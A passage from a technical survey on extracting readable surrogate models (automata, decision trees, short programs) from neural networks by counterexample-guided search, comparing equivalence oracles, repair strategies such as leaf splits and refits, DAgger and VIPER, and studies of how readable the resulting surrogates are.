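| 2 | 3 (2) | 8 (3) | 44 (11) |
| 3 | 5 (3) | 5 (3) | 3,945 (85) |
| 4 | 4 (1) | 4 (1) | 4 (1) |
| 5 | 5 (3) | 32 (6) | 4,953 (115) |
| 6 | 11,975 (67) | 318 (6) | 15,084 (121) |
| 7 | 2 (1) | 5 (1) | 33 (7) |

The small automata in the second column mostly match the languages on which the networks were trained, but they are imperfect surrogates because the networks make mistakes on strings unlike their training data. The hypothesis-based tests found such mistakes in every network except the one for grammar 4. Muškardin treats a larger automaton as more accurate, since each counterexample adds states. This is a crude measure, because an automaton can gain states without agreeing with the network more often. The time limit probably also stopped extraction of the largest automata while the tests were still finding counterexamples.

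In a separate run on grammar 3, the search sped up after the first mistake. The table gives the size of the hypothesis at each check and the number of tests needed to refute it.

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling: states | 1 | 4 | 5 | 21 | 25 | 46 |
| Random sampling: tests | 10 | 3 | 33,929 | 20,143 | 30,111 | none found |
| Hypothesis-based: states | 1 | 4 | 5 | 26 | 39 | 257 |
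| Hypothesis-based: tests | 4 | 5 | 1,428 | 11 | 124 | 12 |

Both methods reached the five-state automaton for the language almost at once, so the next counterexample had to be an error by the network. Once they found one, the hypothesis contained states for the region where the network goes wrong, and the hypothesis-based tests could start from there. Random sampling did not use those states and needed tens of thousands of tests each time.

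The figure of 33,929 is odd because the formula gives at most 6,685 tests at the third check with the stated ε and δ. The run must have used a larger budget or counted tests differently. With the stated budget, the third check would miss, roughly four times in five, an error that occurs once in about 34,000 tests. That fits the main comparison, where random sampling stopped at five states on grammar 3.

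Muškardin also tried to refute automata that the other two oracles had accepted. On balanced parentheses, the state-vector search stopped after two counterexamples, "))" and "(())", and the hypothesis-based tests then found more in 0.4 to 4.8 seconds each. Random sampling also stopped after two counterexamples, the second of which took 2,163 tests to find, and the hypothesis-based tests refuted its automaton after an average of 166 tests. Both accepted automata were therefore wrong. For random sampling, though, this refutes only exact equivalence, and the automaton may still rarely differ from the model it was extracted from under the sampled distribution.

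Knowing a little about the task made the search much faster. Muškardin's transition-focus oracle walks through the hypothesis and chooses, with a set probability, letters that lead to a different state. On balanced parentheses, only the parentheses change the state, so the oracle rarely picks other letters. It needed at most 14 tests per counterexample, while the general version needed up to 354. A wrong guess about the task would only slow the search here, because the search still checks each string against the network.

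Finding more counterexamples does not always make a better surrogate. Muškardin and colleagues won a 2023 competition for extracting simple models from trained networks. One of their automata had 18 states and an error rate of 0.0002 per cent on unseen test data. A stronger oracle found many counterexamples to it, and the automaton grew substantially. For another network, eight states were enough for 100 per cent accuracy, but a stronger oracle led to ten. The 18-state automaton is probably the better choice for a readable summary of normal behaviour, but finding the network's mistakes requires the stronger search.

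If these tests find no counterexample, it is hard to quantify how strongly that supports equivalence. The randomised version lacks even the W-method's conditional proof, and it gives no PAC guarantee because the distribution of tests changes with every hypothesis.

In a decision tree, a leaf that receives 0.1 per cent of inputs gets about one of the 1,199 draws in a random check. Drawing the same number of inputs from every leaf, including some just on either side of each threshold, tests rare leaves as thoroughly as common ones.

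### Searches that follow a score

A random test shows only whether an input produces a disagreement, so a test that finds none doesn't help choose the next input. A guided search uses a number that shows whether it is getting closer to one. *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Robustness-Guided Black-Box Checking* (Waga, 2020) applies this to simulated physical systems. If a car must stay below 120 km/h, for example, the number is the margin, 120 minus the highest speed reached, and a negative margin is a violation. The search changes the input step by step, by hill climbing or a genetic algorithm, to lower the margin. If the learned automaton satisfies the requirement, any violation by the real system is also a counterexample to the automaton.

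Waga's loop with the genetic algorithm refuted more requirements on average than the same loop with random search, and more than a leading testing tool. The advantage may be smaller for neural networks, because a small network can process thousands of random inputs in the several seconds that one run of a driving simulator can take.

A network with continuous inputs has a natural margin. Let s(x) be its score for the surrogate's answer minus its highest score for any other answer. The two models disagree when s(x) is negative, and the network's gradient gives the direction in which s falls fastest. A decision tree has no useful gradient, because its answer is constant within a leaf, so the search works on one leaf at a time. It takes small steps and clips each to the leaf's limits:

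x ← clip(x − η·sign(∇s(x))),

where η is the step size.

Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and outputs yes when s = 0.9 − |x1 − x2| is positive. One leaf of the surrogate covers x1 above 0.5 and x2 up to 0.5, and outputs yes. Within this leaf, the network outputs no only in a small triangle at the corner (1, 0), which makes up 2 per cent of the leaf's area. Starting from (0.7, 0.45) with η = 0.1, the search moves to (0.8, 0.35), (0.9, 0.25), (1, 0.15) and (1, 0.05), where s is −0.05. It therefore finds a counterexample in four steps, while random draws inside the leaf would take about 50 on average. The advantage over random sampling grows with the number of features. A region that requires ten independent features to be in their top tenth contains one input in ten billion, but a gradient search can increase all ten features at once.

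Gradient search fails when it reaches a local minimum that isn't a counterexample or starts where the score is flat, so it needs many starting points. If none of them leads to a counterexample, the search still gives no bound on how often the models disagree. Computing the gradient directly requires the weights, but a user who can see only the scores can estimate it by changing one feature at a time, which takes one or two extra runs per feature per step. The counterexamples may be unrealistic, so it's worth checking them before adding them to the data.

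Strings can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so a guided search has to build them letter by letter. A\* search keeps a queue of partial solutions and always extends the one with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. For counterexamples, the cost so far could be the string's length, and the estimate could come from how close the network is to changing its answer. A\* is sure to find the lowest-cost solution only if the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost, which a network's score does not guarantee.

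*Extracting Context-Free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks using Tree-Automata Learning* (2021) combines A\* search with random sampling to learn grammars that can describe nested brackets. The A\* search runs over the state vectors of a recurrent network, so it can't be used on transformers. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* therefore replaces it with random sampling, which works on any model with a yes-or-no output.

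The same work fixes a flaw in the earlier method that no oracle could have found. If *a* opens a bracket and *b* closes one, the string *aab* is ill-matched, and the earlier learner recorded "no" for such strings without running the network. The newer method runs the network once on each of them. If the network accepts any, no grammar of that type can describe the network. If it accepts none, the evidence is weaker, because the strings come from the learner's own queries, not from a fixed distribution.

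A specification can also guide the search, as in the black-box checking of software described earlier. Khmelnitsky and colleagues apply the idea to recurrent networks. In their example, the network should accept only valid XML documents, and the specification is a simple automaton that requires every opening tag to have a later closing tag. The method samples at random only when the hypothesis satisfies the specification, looking for strings that the network accepts and the hypothesis rejects.

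In their experiments, this method found misclassified strings faster than either random sampling alone or extracting a complete automaton before checking it. It often found whole groups of related errors, because if a bad string passes through a loop in the hypothesis, repeating the loop produces more strings to test on the network. The method ignores disagreements that don't affect the specification, so it is useful for finding particular errors but not for measuring fidelity.

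### Asking a solver about each leaf

A decision tree with one threshold per test divides the inputs into boxes. Each leaf is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for every feature, and the surrogate gives one answer throughout it. Checking a 16-leaf tree against the network therefore reduces to 16 questions of the form "does the network give this class to every input in this box?". This is the subset query that Craven and Shavlik needed in 1994, when hidden layers made it hard to answer. For a leaf with answer c and box B, the solver has to show that

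score_c(x) > score_j(x) for every x in B and every other class j.

TREPAN's m-of-n tests require more questions, because the inputs that satisfy "2 of x1, x2, x3" make up three overlapping boxes.

The two-input network from the gradient example can be built with two ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise:

s = 0.9 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x2 − x1).

Suppose another leaf of the surrogate covers x1 and x2 up to 0.5 and answers yes. Each ReLU ranges from 0 to 0.5, so treating them as independent gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the score, which doesn't settle whether the network always answers yes there. A solver splits the problem into two cases. If x1 is at least x2, the second unit outputs 0 and the score is at least 0.4. The other case is symmetrical, so the network answers yes throughout the leaf. In the leaf from the gradient example, the solver would find that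 the score falls to −0.1 at (1, 0) and return that point.

There are three possible outcomes.

- **Proved.** The network and the surrogate agree on the whole box, including inputs that nobody has tried.
- **Counterexample.** The solver returns an input on which they differ. It should be run on the real network, because some solvers reason with exact arithmetic and the network rounds.
- **Timeout.** The solver reached its time limit without an answer. This is no evidence of agreement, since the hardest boxes are often those where the network's score comes close to changing sign.

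The difficulty depends mainly on how many units can switch between on and off within the box. Thirty such units give about a billion combinations. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but the problem is NP-hard in general. Modern solvers can settle most questions about a standard test case, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. They can also prove properties of image classifiers with millions of weights, but usually only for tiny changes to a single image. A leaf near the top of a tree covers half the range of a feature or more, which leaves many more units undecided, so the size of the largest network in a verifier's benchmarks is a poor guide to whether it can check a tree.

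Proving only some of the leaves is still useful. Suppose the solver proves 12 of the 16 leaves, and 82 per cent of inputs fall into them. Fidelity is then at least 82 per cent under that input distribution. Random sampling can skip the proved leaves, which cuts the first check from 5,299 network runs to 954 when ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. If the solver times out on a box, splitting the box in half and running the solver on each half often helps, because fewer units can switch in a smaller box.

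Automata cannot be checked in this way because strings of unlimited length cannot be divided into a finite list of boxes. Khmelnitsky and colleagues mention two methods that convert a recurrent network into an ordinary one for verification, but both cover only a limited number of steps. For unlimited strings, no procedure can settle the question for every recurrent network, as the discussion of convergence explains.

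### Which search to run first

A sensible procedure starts with the cheapest search and uses the expensive ones only on hypotheses that survive it.

1. Run the new surrogate on every input for which the network's answer is already on file, including held-out data. This costs no network runs.
2. Draw up to n(i) fresh inputs from a distribution chosen in advance, and compare the two models on them.
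3. If they agree on all of these, run a search that works differently: hypothesis-based tests for an automaton, or gradient search in each leaf for a tree on continuous inputs.
4. If any search finds a disagreement, simplify the input, add it to the data, rebuild the surrogate and go back to step 1.
5. If none does, give the leaves of a tree to a solver when the network is small enough. Otherwise stop, and record which searches found nothing and what budget each had.

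The first rounds rarely require a sophisticated search. On grammar 3, random sampling and the hypothesis-based tests each refuted the first two hypotheses within ten tests. Waga cites a survey with a similar conclusion, that early in learning it is better to look for a counterexample than to try to prove equivalence.

The second search should differ from the first because repeating the same one would probably miss the same errors. Random sampling misses rare disagreements, even those that are obvious from the structure of the hypothesis. A guided search can miss common ones if it looks in the wrong places, as the search through state vectors did when it accepted a two-state automaton for a five-state language. Hypothesis-based tests alone give no PAC guarantee. When they are combined with random sampling, the guarantee from step 2 still holds for the final surrogate, provided that every sampling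 check draws fresh inputs and i counts those checks.

Simplifying counterexamples takes little compute and makes the next hypothesis easier to read. For strings, a program deletes one symbol at a time and keeps the deletion if the network and the hypothesis still disagree. Muškardin's experiments produced the counterexample "((ik()fa))". If the network accepts ((())) and the hypothesis handles nesting only to depth two, the program can reduce the string to ((())) in ten network runs. Deleting a letter preserves the disagreement, but deleting a parenthesis unbalances the string, so both models should reject it and the parenthesis stays.

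For tabular data, the same program can reset each feature to its median and keep the reset if the models still disagree. If only one unusual value, say x7 = 0.95, is needed to make the models differ on a patient, the learner and the reader can both identify the feature the surrogate is missing.

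## Adding a counterexample: patching one place or refitting the whole

When a search finds a counterexample, the loop must change the surrogate to match the network on that input. A local patch leaves the rest of the surrogate unchanged, while a global refit on the enlarged data can correct the surrogate's output on many other inputs but can also undo earlier repairs. L\* splits a state, which corrects the surrogate on many strings at once. Trees and programs have no such rule for generalising, so the number of inputs a repair affects depends on how the loop makes it.

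### Repairing a small tree

Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. It outputs yes when x1 is above 0.5 and no otherwise, except in two pockets:

- In pocket P, where x1 is above 0.5 and x2 is above 0.9, it outputs no. P holds 5 per cent of all inputs.
- In pocket Q, where x1 is at most 0.5 and x2 is below 0.04, it outputs yes. Q holds 2 per cent.

The surrogate is the tree with at most two tests that makes the fewest errors on 100 labelled inputs. Five of these inputs lie in P, including p = (0.7, 0.95), a counterexample from an earlier round. None lies in Q, a region that a random sample of 100 inputs misses about one time in eight. The tree tests whether x1 is above 0.5 and, if so, whether x2 is above 0.9. It agrees with the network on 98 per cent of inputs. The search now finds the counterexample q = (0.3, 0.01), where the network outputs yes and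 the tree outputs no.

The loop can record q as an exception, which it looks up before using the tree. This corrects q and nothing else.

The learner can also split the leaf that made the error. That leaf holds q and about 50 inputs with the answer no, whose lowest x2 is 0.05. The learner puts a new test halfway between that value and q's, at 0.03. The split corrects three quarters of Q and raises fidelity to 99.5 per cent.

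Refitting on the data with q added returns the same tree, because a two-test tree can represent only one of the pockets, and P contains five data points while Q contains one. The tree is still wrong on q, and the next search can find q again.

Finally, the loop can query the network on neighbours of q and add them all. Suppose it draws 30 inputs with x1 between 0.1 and 0.5 and x2 between 0 and 0.06. The network outputs yes on about 20 of them and no on the other 10. Q now outweighs P by 21 points to five, so the refitted tree corrects Q and drops the test for P. The tree now classifies q correctly but misclassifies p, and fidelity falls to 95 per cent.

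| Repair | Tests | q | p | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | wrong | right | 98% |
| Exception for q | 2, plus the exception | right | right | 98% |
| Split of the leaf | 3 | right | right | 99.5% |
| Refit with q, at most two tests | 2 | wrong | right | 98% |
| Refit with q and 30 neighbours, at most two tests | 2 | right | **wrong** | 95% |
| Refit with q and 30 neighbours, at most three tests | 3 | right | right | almost 100% |

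Adding an exception cannot make the surrogate wrong again on any earlier counterexample. Splitting a leaf can do so only for earlier counterexamples that reach that leaf, and for none of them if the learner fits the new test to the cases stored there. Refitting the tree can do so for all of them, because it may replace the test at the root.

### Making a single point count

A refit can ignore one point even without a size limit, because many learners instead penalize each test, as in the formula L + λ·R from the start. If L is the share of the data on which the models differ and λ is 0.02 per test, then a new test in a data set of 100 inputs has to remove more than two errors to be worth adding. With 10,000 inputs, it has to remove more than 200, so one counterexample counts for less as the loop collects more data.

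One remedy is to give the counterexample more weight. In the example, with λ = 0.02 and no size limit, a weight of three is enough for the learner to add the third test and keep the other two. With a limit of two tests, the learner gets q wrong until q's weight exceeds five, and then corrects q but gets P wrong. When the surrogate has no room to correct both errors, the weight determines which one remains.

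Neighbourhood queries also show how far the disagreement extends, provided the box is wide enough to contain both answers. The 10 neighbours for which the network outputs "no" put the new threshold close to 0.04, whereas q alone gave 0.03. If every neighbour disagrees with the surrogate, the learner still has to guess where the pocket ends. For a tree, the sampler that Bastani and colleagues use to grow nodes can supply neighbours inside the faulty leaf.

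Neighbours distort the data, though, because the box around q covers 2.4 per cent of inputs but supplies almost a quarter of the enlarged data set. Giving each neighbour a weight of 0.08 restores the right proportion. A tree limited to two tests then keeps P, the larger pocket, which is better for average fidelity but still gets the new counterexample wrong.

A hard check prevents silent reversals. The loop stores every past counterexample with the network's answer, runs each new surrogate on all of them and rejects it if any answer is wrong. This takes no new network queries. But if the surrogate can't grow, the check can make it less accurate overall. The best two-test tree that is right on both p and q moves the first threshold down to just below 0.3 and is wrong on about 18 per cent of all inputs. A loop with a hard check therefore needs to be able to add a test or record an exception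 when a refit fails.

### Ripple-down rules

Local patching has a long history in expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. Compton and Jansen proposed ripple-down rules after maintaining GARVAN-ES1, an expert system for thyroid diagnosis. In ordinary rule bases, a new rule can interfere with old ones, and this gets worse as the system grows. In a ripple-down system, each case gets its conclusion from exactly one rule. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert attaches an exception to that rule, and conclusions can change only for cases the rule used to decide.

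The system also stores the case that prompted each rule, called its cornerstone case. When the expert writes an exception, the system shows the new case beside the cornerstone case, and the expert picks a difference between them that justifies the new conclusion. The exception can then apply to other cases, while the cornerstone case keeps its correct conclusion.

Compton and Jansen had a philosophical reason for working this way. According to *Ripple Down Rules*, UNSW's annotated list of papers, their 1990 article argues that experts cannot explain how they reach a conclusion, only justify it in a particular context, so one has to acquire knowledge incrementally and case by case.

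A network doesn't provide reasons for its outputs, but it can be queried any number of times, and a program can use these queries to find the relevant difference. In the example, suppose the cornerstone case for the rule "no if x1 is at most 0.5" is (0.2, 0.6). The program swaps one feature at a time between that case and q. The network still outputs yes on (0.2, 0.01) but outputs no on (0.3, 0.6), so the low x2 is responsible. Ten binary-search queries between 0.01 and 0.6 then place the threshold at 0.04. After twelve queries in total, the exception "yes if x2 is below 0.04" corrects the whole of Q and cannot affect P. This works so well because a single feature separates the pocket from the rest of the leaf. A pocket with limits on several features would need a search for each one.

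### Patches that come with a proof

The exceptions above reach as far as a sample or an expert suggests. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, extend each patch as far as they can prove it safe. Their source networks control physical systems such as a pendulum, and their surrogates are short programs that choose the control action with a linear formula. The aim is a program that resembles the network and never lets the system reach an unsafe state. When one formula can't do this from every start state, the loop adds branches:

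1. Pick a start state that no branch covers.
2. Take all start states within a distance r of it, with r at first large enough to include every start state.
3. Search for coefficients with which the formula imitates the network on the states that the program itself reaches, with a large penalty for unsafe states.
4. Look for an invariant, a region that contains the chosen start states and no unsafe state, and that the system never leaves under the formula.
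5. If the solver finds no invariant, halve r and go back to step 2. Otherwise add the formula and its invariant as a new branch, and go back to step 1 unless the branches now cover every start state.

One example is the Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with a position x and a velocity y. The first branch sets the control action to 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant does not contain the start state (2.249, 2), so the loop returns that state as a counterexample and builds a second branch, 0.88x − 2.34y. The two invariants together cover every start state, though neither formula alone is provably safe from all of them. The finished program checks which invariant contains the current state and applies the matching formula.

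Adding a branch doesn't change how the earlier branches behave, because the program uses the new branch only in states outside the earlier invariants. The loop tries the largest region first and shrinks it only when the proof fails, so each patch corrects many start states. Of the 15 control systems that Zhu and colleagues tested, 11 needed a single formula, and the others needed two to four. The loop isn't guaranteed to end, because the region can shrink without limit.

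These counterexamples are start states without a safety proof rather than disagreements with the network, so a program can pass every check in the loop and still be a poor copy. On one cart-pole task, the system took an average of 1,913 steps to settle under the program alone, and 681 under the network with the program as a safeguard. Zhu and colleagues intend the program to be used as this safeguard, which they call a shield. The network stays in control, and the program overrides it only if the network's next action would take the system out of the proven region. On the pendulum, the network alone reached an unsafe state in 60 of 1,000 simulated runs, and the shield prevented all 60 failures by overriding the network 65 times.

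### Refitting on the states that a controller reaches

A controller's errors can compound, as the cart-pole trees suggested, and a copy that drifts into states the network never visits has no training data there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a copy that errs on a share ε of the states the network visits can incur an extra loss of up to T²ε over T steps. With ε at 1 per cent and T at 100, that allows a mistake at every step. A copy that errs on 1 per cent of the states it visits itself makes one mistake on average over the same 100 steps.

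Their method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), therefore collects data where the copy goes:

1. Let the expert control the system, record the states and the expert's actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Let the current copy control the system and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of these states with the action that the expert would have taken.
4. Add them to all the earlier data, refit the copy on everything, and go back to step 2.
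5. After a fixed number of rounds, return the copy that does best on validation runs.

Step 5 matters because a later copy is not always better than an earlier one. The theory guarantees only that some copy in the sequence does almost as well on the states it reaches itself as the best single policy does on all the collected data, and it assumes a strongly convex loss.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In a kart race, a human player was the expert and the copy steered by a linear formula. Training on more of the human's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and had no examples of recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the copy trained only on the expert's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger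 collected those stuck positions, and the copy learned to get free.

The Mario experiment also showed the same distortion that neighbours caused in the small tree. When the early copies controlled Mario alone, they produced a lot of data from the same stuck positions. Letting the expert take over part of the time in early rounds gave more varied data and a slightly higher average distance, 3,030 instead of 2,980 on stages about 4,250 long.

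### VIPER: weighting states by what a mistake costs

DAgger counts every wrong action equally, which can be misleading for a controller. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) gives an example in which the network walks left along a row of states and turns off just before the end to collect a reward of T. A policy that always goes left differs from the network only at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right differs at every step but one, yet earns almost T from another reward at the opposite end.

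Their extractor, VIPER, keeps DAgger's loop but refits a decision tree on a weighted sample of the data. Each state s gets the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the total reward that the network expects from s, Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action a first and then carries on as usual, and the minimum runs over all actions. The weight is therefore the most that one wrong action could cost. If the pole in the cart-pole task is about to fall, the best action might be worth 150 and the worst 20, a weight of 130. With the pole upright and still, they might be worth 150 and 148, a weight of 2. The weighted sample then contains the first state 65 times as often as the second, and the tree learner spends its tests accordingly. For networks that output only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q.

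The experiments produced much smaller trees. VIPER ran 80 rounds of ten games each on the video game Pong, with positions and velocities as inputs instead of pixels. The table gives the smallest tree that reached each score, where 21 is perfect.

| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

On cart-pole, a tree with a single test earned the maximum reward. On a simulated running robot, the tree earned nearly as much reward as the network (4,014 against 4,189), but with 9,757 nodes it was far too large to read. These scores measure reward, not fidelity. A tree can earn the maximum reward while often choosing different actions from the network in states where the choice hardly matters.

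*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that extraction gives a poor controller whenever no tree approximates the network well, and reweighting the data can't change that.

VIPER does not search for disagreements. It labels every state the tree reaches, including the many where the tree and network already agree. A disagreement enters the data only if the tree happens to visit it, so some can be missed. In the paper's simplified Pong, where the player faces a wall, VIPER extracted a 31-node tree that played perfectly in 50 test games. But a solver then found a start position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault.

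Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by hand. They found the region where it took a clearly bad action and added a test at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Since a test at the top can override any leaf, they ran the solver again, and it proved that the patched tree never loses. The check took less than five seconds. They left automatic repair of such errors to future work.

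### Language models that revise regular expressions

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, a June 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, replaces the fitting algorithm with a language model. The surrogate is a regular expression, a pattern that describes a set of strings and is equivalent to a finite automaton. In each round, the model receives its previous expression and all the labelled strings so far, then writes a new expression. This is a global refit because the model can rewrite the whole expression.

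The target in these experiments was a known regular expression, not a neural network. The program could therefore answer every equivalence query exactly, by building an automaton for the difference between the target and the candidate expression and reading counterexamples from it. Liu and colleagues graded the targets mainly by star depth, which is how deeply repetitions are nested. "Simple" targets used three letters and the basic operators, and "extended" ones used a larger alphabet and operators such as negation. The table gives the share of runs that found the exact target in the hardest group of each.

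| Method | Simple, depth 4 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelled strings, no counterexamples | 3.2% | 38.9% |
| Counterexamples | 23.8% | 68.5% |
| Counterexamples, reflection and repair | 38.1% | 74.1% |

Most of the gain came from the counterexamples. The model without them could receive up to 3,000 labelled strings, about as many as the other two methods could collect in 12 rounds, so the choice of strings mattered more than their number. Results also depended on the language model. These figures are for the open model gpt-oss-120b, whereas GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting found 85.7 per cent of the simple targets at depth 4 with the full method.

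The program groups counterexamples into clusters by merging letters that lead to the same state of the difference automaton into one symbol. For example, S[0-9]#run stands for the ten strings from S0#run to S9#run. Like neighbourhood queries, clusters show the learner which parts of the string matter. With the rest of the method unchanged, clusters raised success at depth 2 from 47.6 to 85.7 per cent on simple targets and from 61.1 to 77.8 per cent on extended targets.

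Repair is a version of the hard check in which a program tests whether the new expression is valid and gives the right answer on every string collected so far. If it fails, the model gets the errors back and tries again. After three tries, the loop keeps the best attempt even if it still misclassifies some strings, which may include old counterexamples. Removing repair cut success on simple targets at depth 3 from 76.2 to 66.7 per cent but made no difference on extended targets at depth 2. Reflection, which asks the model to explain what was wrong with its last attempt, had mixed results.

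Telling the model to prefer short expressions had little effect. Removing the instruction lowered success from 76.2 to 71.4 per cent on simple targets at depth 3 and raised it from 77.8 to 83.3 per cent on extended targets at depth 2. Each comparison used about 20 expressions with one run each, so differences this small may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues observed that the model wrote long, overly specific expressions mainly in the early rounds, and that later counterexamples corrected this anyway.

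If the target were a neural network, the loop would have no exact equivalence check and no difference automaton to supply the clusters. It could approximate the clusters by changing one symbol at a time in a counterexample and running the network on each variant. A network's mistakes may also not follow a short pattern, whereas every target in this study started as a regular expression.

### Which repair to choose

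A few membership queries around the counterexample can help choose the repair. If the loop draws 20 neighbours and the surrogate is right about all of them, the disagreement is probably isolated, and an exception is enough. Even that is needed only if the input matters. If many neighbours disagree and they all reach the same leaf, the natural repair is to split that leaf, using the neighbours or a binary search to place the threshold.

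Splitting a leaf is especially useful late in the loop, when a solver has already proved some of the leaves or a person has studied the tree, because the leaves it doesn't touch keep their proofs and their meaning. After a refit, a proof carries over only to new leaves that lie inside an old proved region and give the same answer.

A refit is better in the early rounds, when the surrogate is still rough, and whenever counterexamples keep appearing in many different leaves, which usually means that a test near the root is wrong. In the earlier example, the network outputs 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is 1, but the tree tests the irrelevant inputs x3 and x4. Patching would add the same three tests to each of the tree's four leaves, for a total of 15 tests, while a new tree needs only three. A greedy learner might well choose the wrong root again, so the refit should use a learner that can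 search over whole trees.

For controllers, refitting on the states the surrogate reaches is the safer default, since a patch can lead the system into states that nobody has checked. If the aim is a good controller and some mistakes are much worse than others, VIPER's weights are worth using. A surrogate meant to describe the network also needs unweighted data, or it may not match the network in the many states where the choice of action matters little.

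The two approaches also combine well. A loop can patch each counterexample as it arrives and refit on the full data after every 20 or so patches, weighting neighbours by their true share of inputs. It then keeps the refitted surrogate only if the new surrogate passes the hard check and does at least as well as the patched one on fresh inputs.

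## How surrogates grow and become unreadable

Almost every repair makes the surrogate larger. L\* adds at least one state for each counterexample it processes, and splitting a leaf replaces one leaf with two. A loop that runs long enough can therefore produce a surrogate that matches the network closely but is too large to read, which defeats the purpose of extracting it.

L\* adds states only on evidence from the network, so a large hypothesis automaton reflects complicated behaviour in the network. A tree can also grow because of a badly chosen early test, as in the earlier example where patching took 15 tests and a fresh tree took three.

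### A boundary that no tree can finish

A surrogate tree can grow without end when the network's boundary is slanted, as in the example from the discussion of trees, where the network outputs yes when x1 + x2 is greater than 1. The staircase tree cuts the square of evenly spread inputs into k vertical strips and uses one threshold on x2 in each, so it has 2k leaves.

Within a strip the boundary falls by 1/k from left to right, so the best threshold is its height in the middle of the strip. The tree is then wrong on two small triangles, one on each side of the middle. Their short sides are 1/(2k) long, so each has an area of 1/(8k²). Over all the strips, the disagreement is

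k × 2 × 1/(8k²) = 1/(4k).

The tree disagrees with the network on 5 per cent of inputs with 10 leaves, 0.5 per cent with 100, and 0.05 per cent with 1,000. No finite tree matches the network on every input. Each leaf is a box with a single answer, and if finitely many boxes cover the network's decision boundary, at least one must contain a stretch of it, so the tree gives the same answer to inputs on both sides.

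The oracle's tolerance therefore determines how large the tree gets, and a random check that is ten times stricter produces a final tree about ten times as large.

Extra features make this much worse. If the network adds three features and outputs yes when the sum is above 1.5, the strips become square columns, and this construction needs roughly 1,100 leaves to reduce the disagreement to 1 per cent.

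### Growth in extracted automata

Weiss and colleagues trained a network to recognise simple e-mail addresses. It classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly, but their search found mistakes within seconds, such as accepting 25.net, which has no @ sign. After seven counterexamples, none longer than seven characters, L\* proposed an automaton with 134 states. This automaton agreed with the network on close to 50 per cent of the training strings, which is chance level because half of them were valid addresses.

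Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network's behaviour was too complicated for any small DFA. That is plausible, but the run, limited to 400 seconds, stopped while L\* was processing the next counterexample, so the 134-state automaton may have been only a poor intermediate hypothesis.

In another experiment, growth made no difference to measured fidelity. The language consisted of strings that contain the digits 1 to 5 in order, with repeats allowed and letters scattered among them. A seven-state automaton describes it, and L\* proposed that automaton after 9.5 seconds. About 85 seconds later, the search found that the network wrongly accepted *aca11*. When time ran out, the automaton had 118 states and agreed with the network on the whole training set. The seven-state automaton had agreed with it there too, because it describes the language correctly and the network classified every training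 string correctly. The other 111 states describe behaviour that the training set never tests.

Six states are enough to recognize simple JSON lists, but extraction from a network trained on them produced an automaton with 441 states and perfect agreement on the training set. Some other extractions passed 30,000 states, which is why extraction has limits on time or size.

The journal version, *Extracting Automata from RNNs using Queries and Counterexamples*, links the size of an extracted automaton to how well the network has learned its task. Its 180 networks were trained on randomly generated automata. On ten-state targets, the networks with 50 hidden values per layer reached test accuracies of 91 per cent (LSTM) and 94 per cent (GRU), and the extracted automata had 68 and 76 states on average. Networks with 500 hidden values reached 100 per cent, and the extracted automata had exactly ten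 states. An automaton much larger than the task requires therefore suggests that the network has learned the task imperfectly, even when the automaton is too large to read.

### What people can read

Researchers usually measure readability by size, but they count different things. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) lists the number of rules, the number of features they use, the length of the longest rule and the overlap between rules. For an automaton, the number of states can understate its size because each state has an arrow for every symbol. The e-mail automaton has 134 states and 38 symbols, so it has 5,092 arrows, although a drawing could merge arrows between the same two states.

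User studies support size as a rough guide to readability. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues tested decision tables, trees and rules on business students with no experience of any of them. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model and judged whether two models were equivalent. They did best with decision tables, and took longer as the tasks became more complex.

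Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) ran the most detailed study of how comprehensible trees are, *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*. They gave 69 data-mining researchers, IT specialists and students 98 questions about trees that classify animals, and 52 people answered them all. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% |
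| Say which features would have to change for a different class | 87.7% |
| Find the unusual property of a few animals in a class | 72.8% |

The last task most resembles inspecting a surrogate, and it was the hardest. Experts got 89 per cent of its questions right and students 64 per cent, on trees with at most 11 leaves.

Piltaver and colleagues also asked people to rate how hard each tree was to understand. Across 11 trees, the average rating correlated with the number of leaves (0.97), the number of nodes (0.88) and depth (0.57). More than 90 per cent of respondents found a tree with 4 leaves easier to understand than one with 10. Tree size had a clearer effect on how long people took and how difficult they found the questions than on their accuracy.

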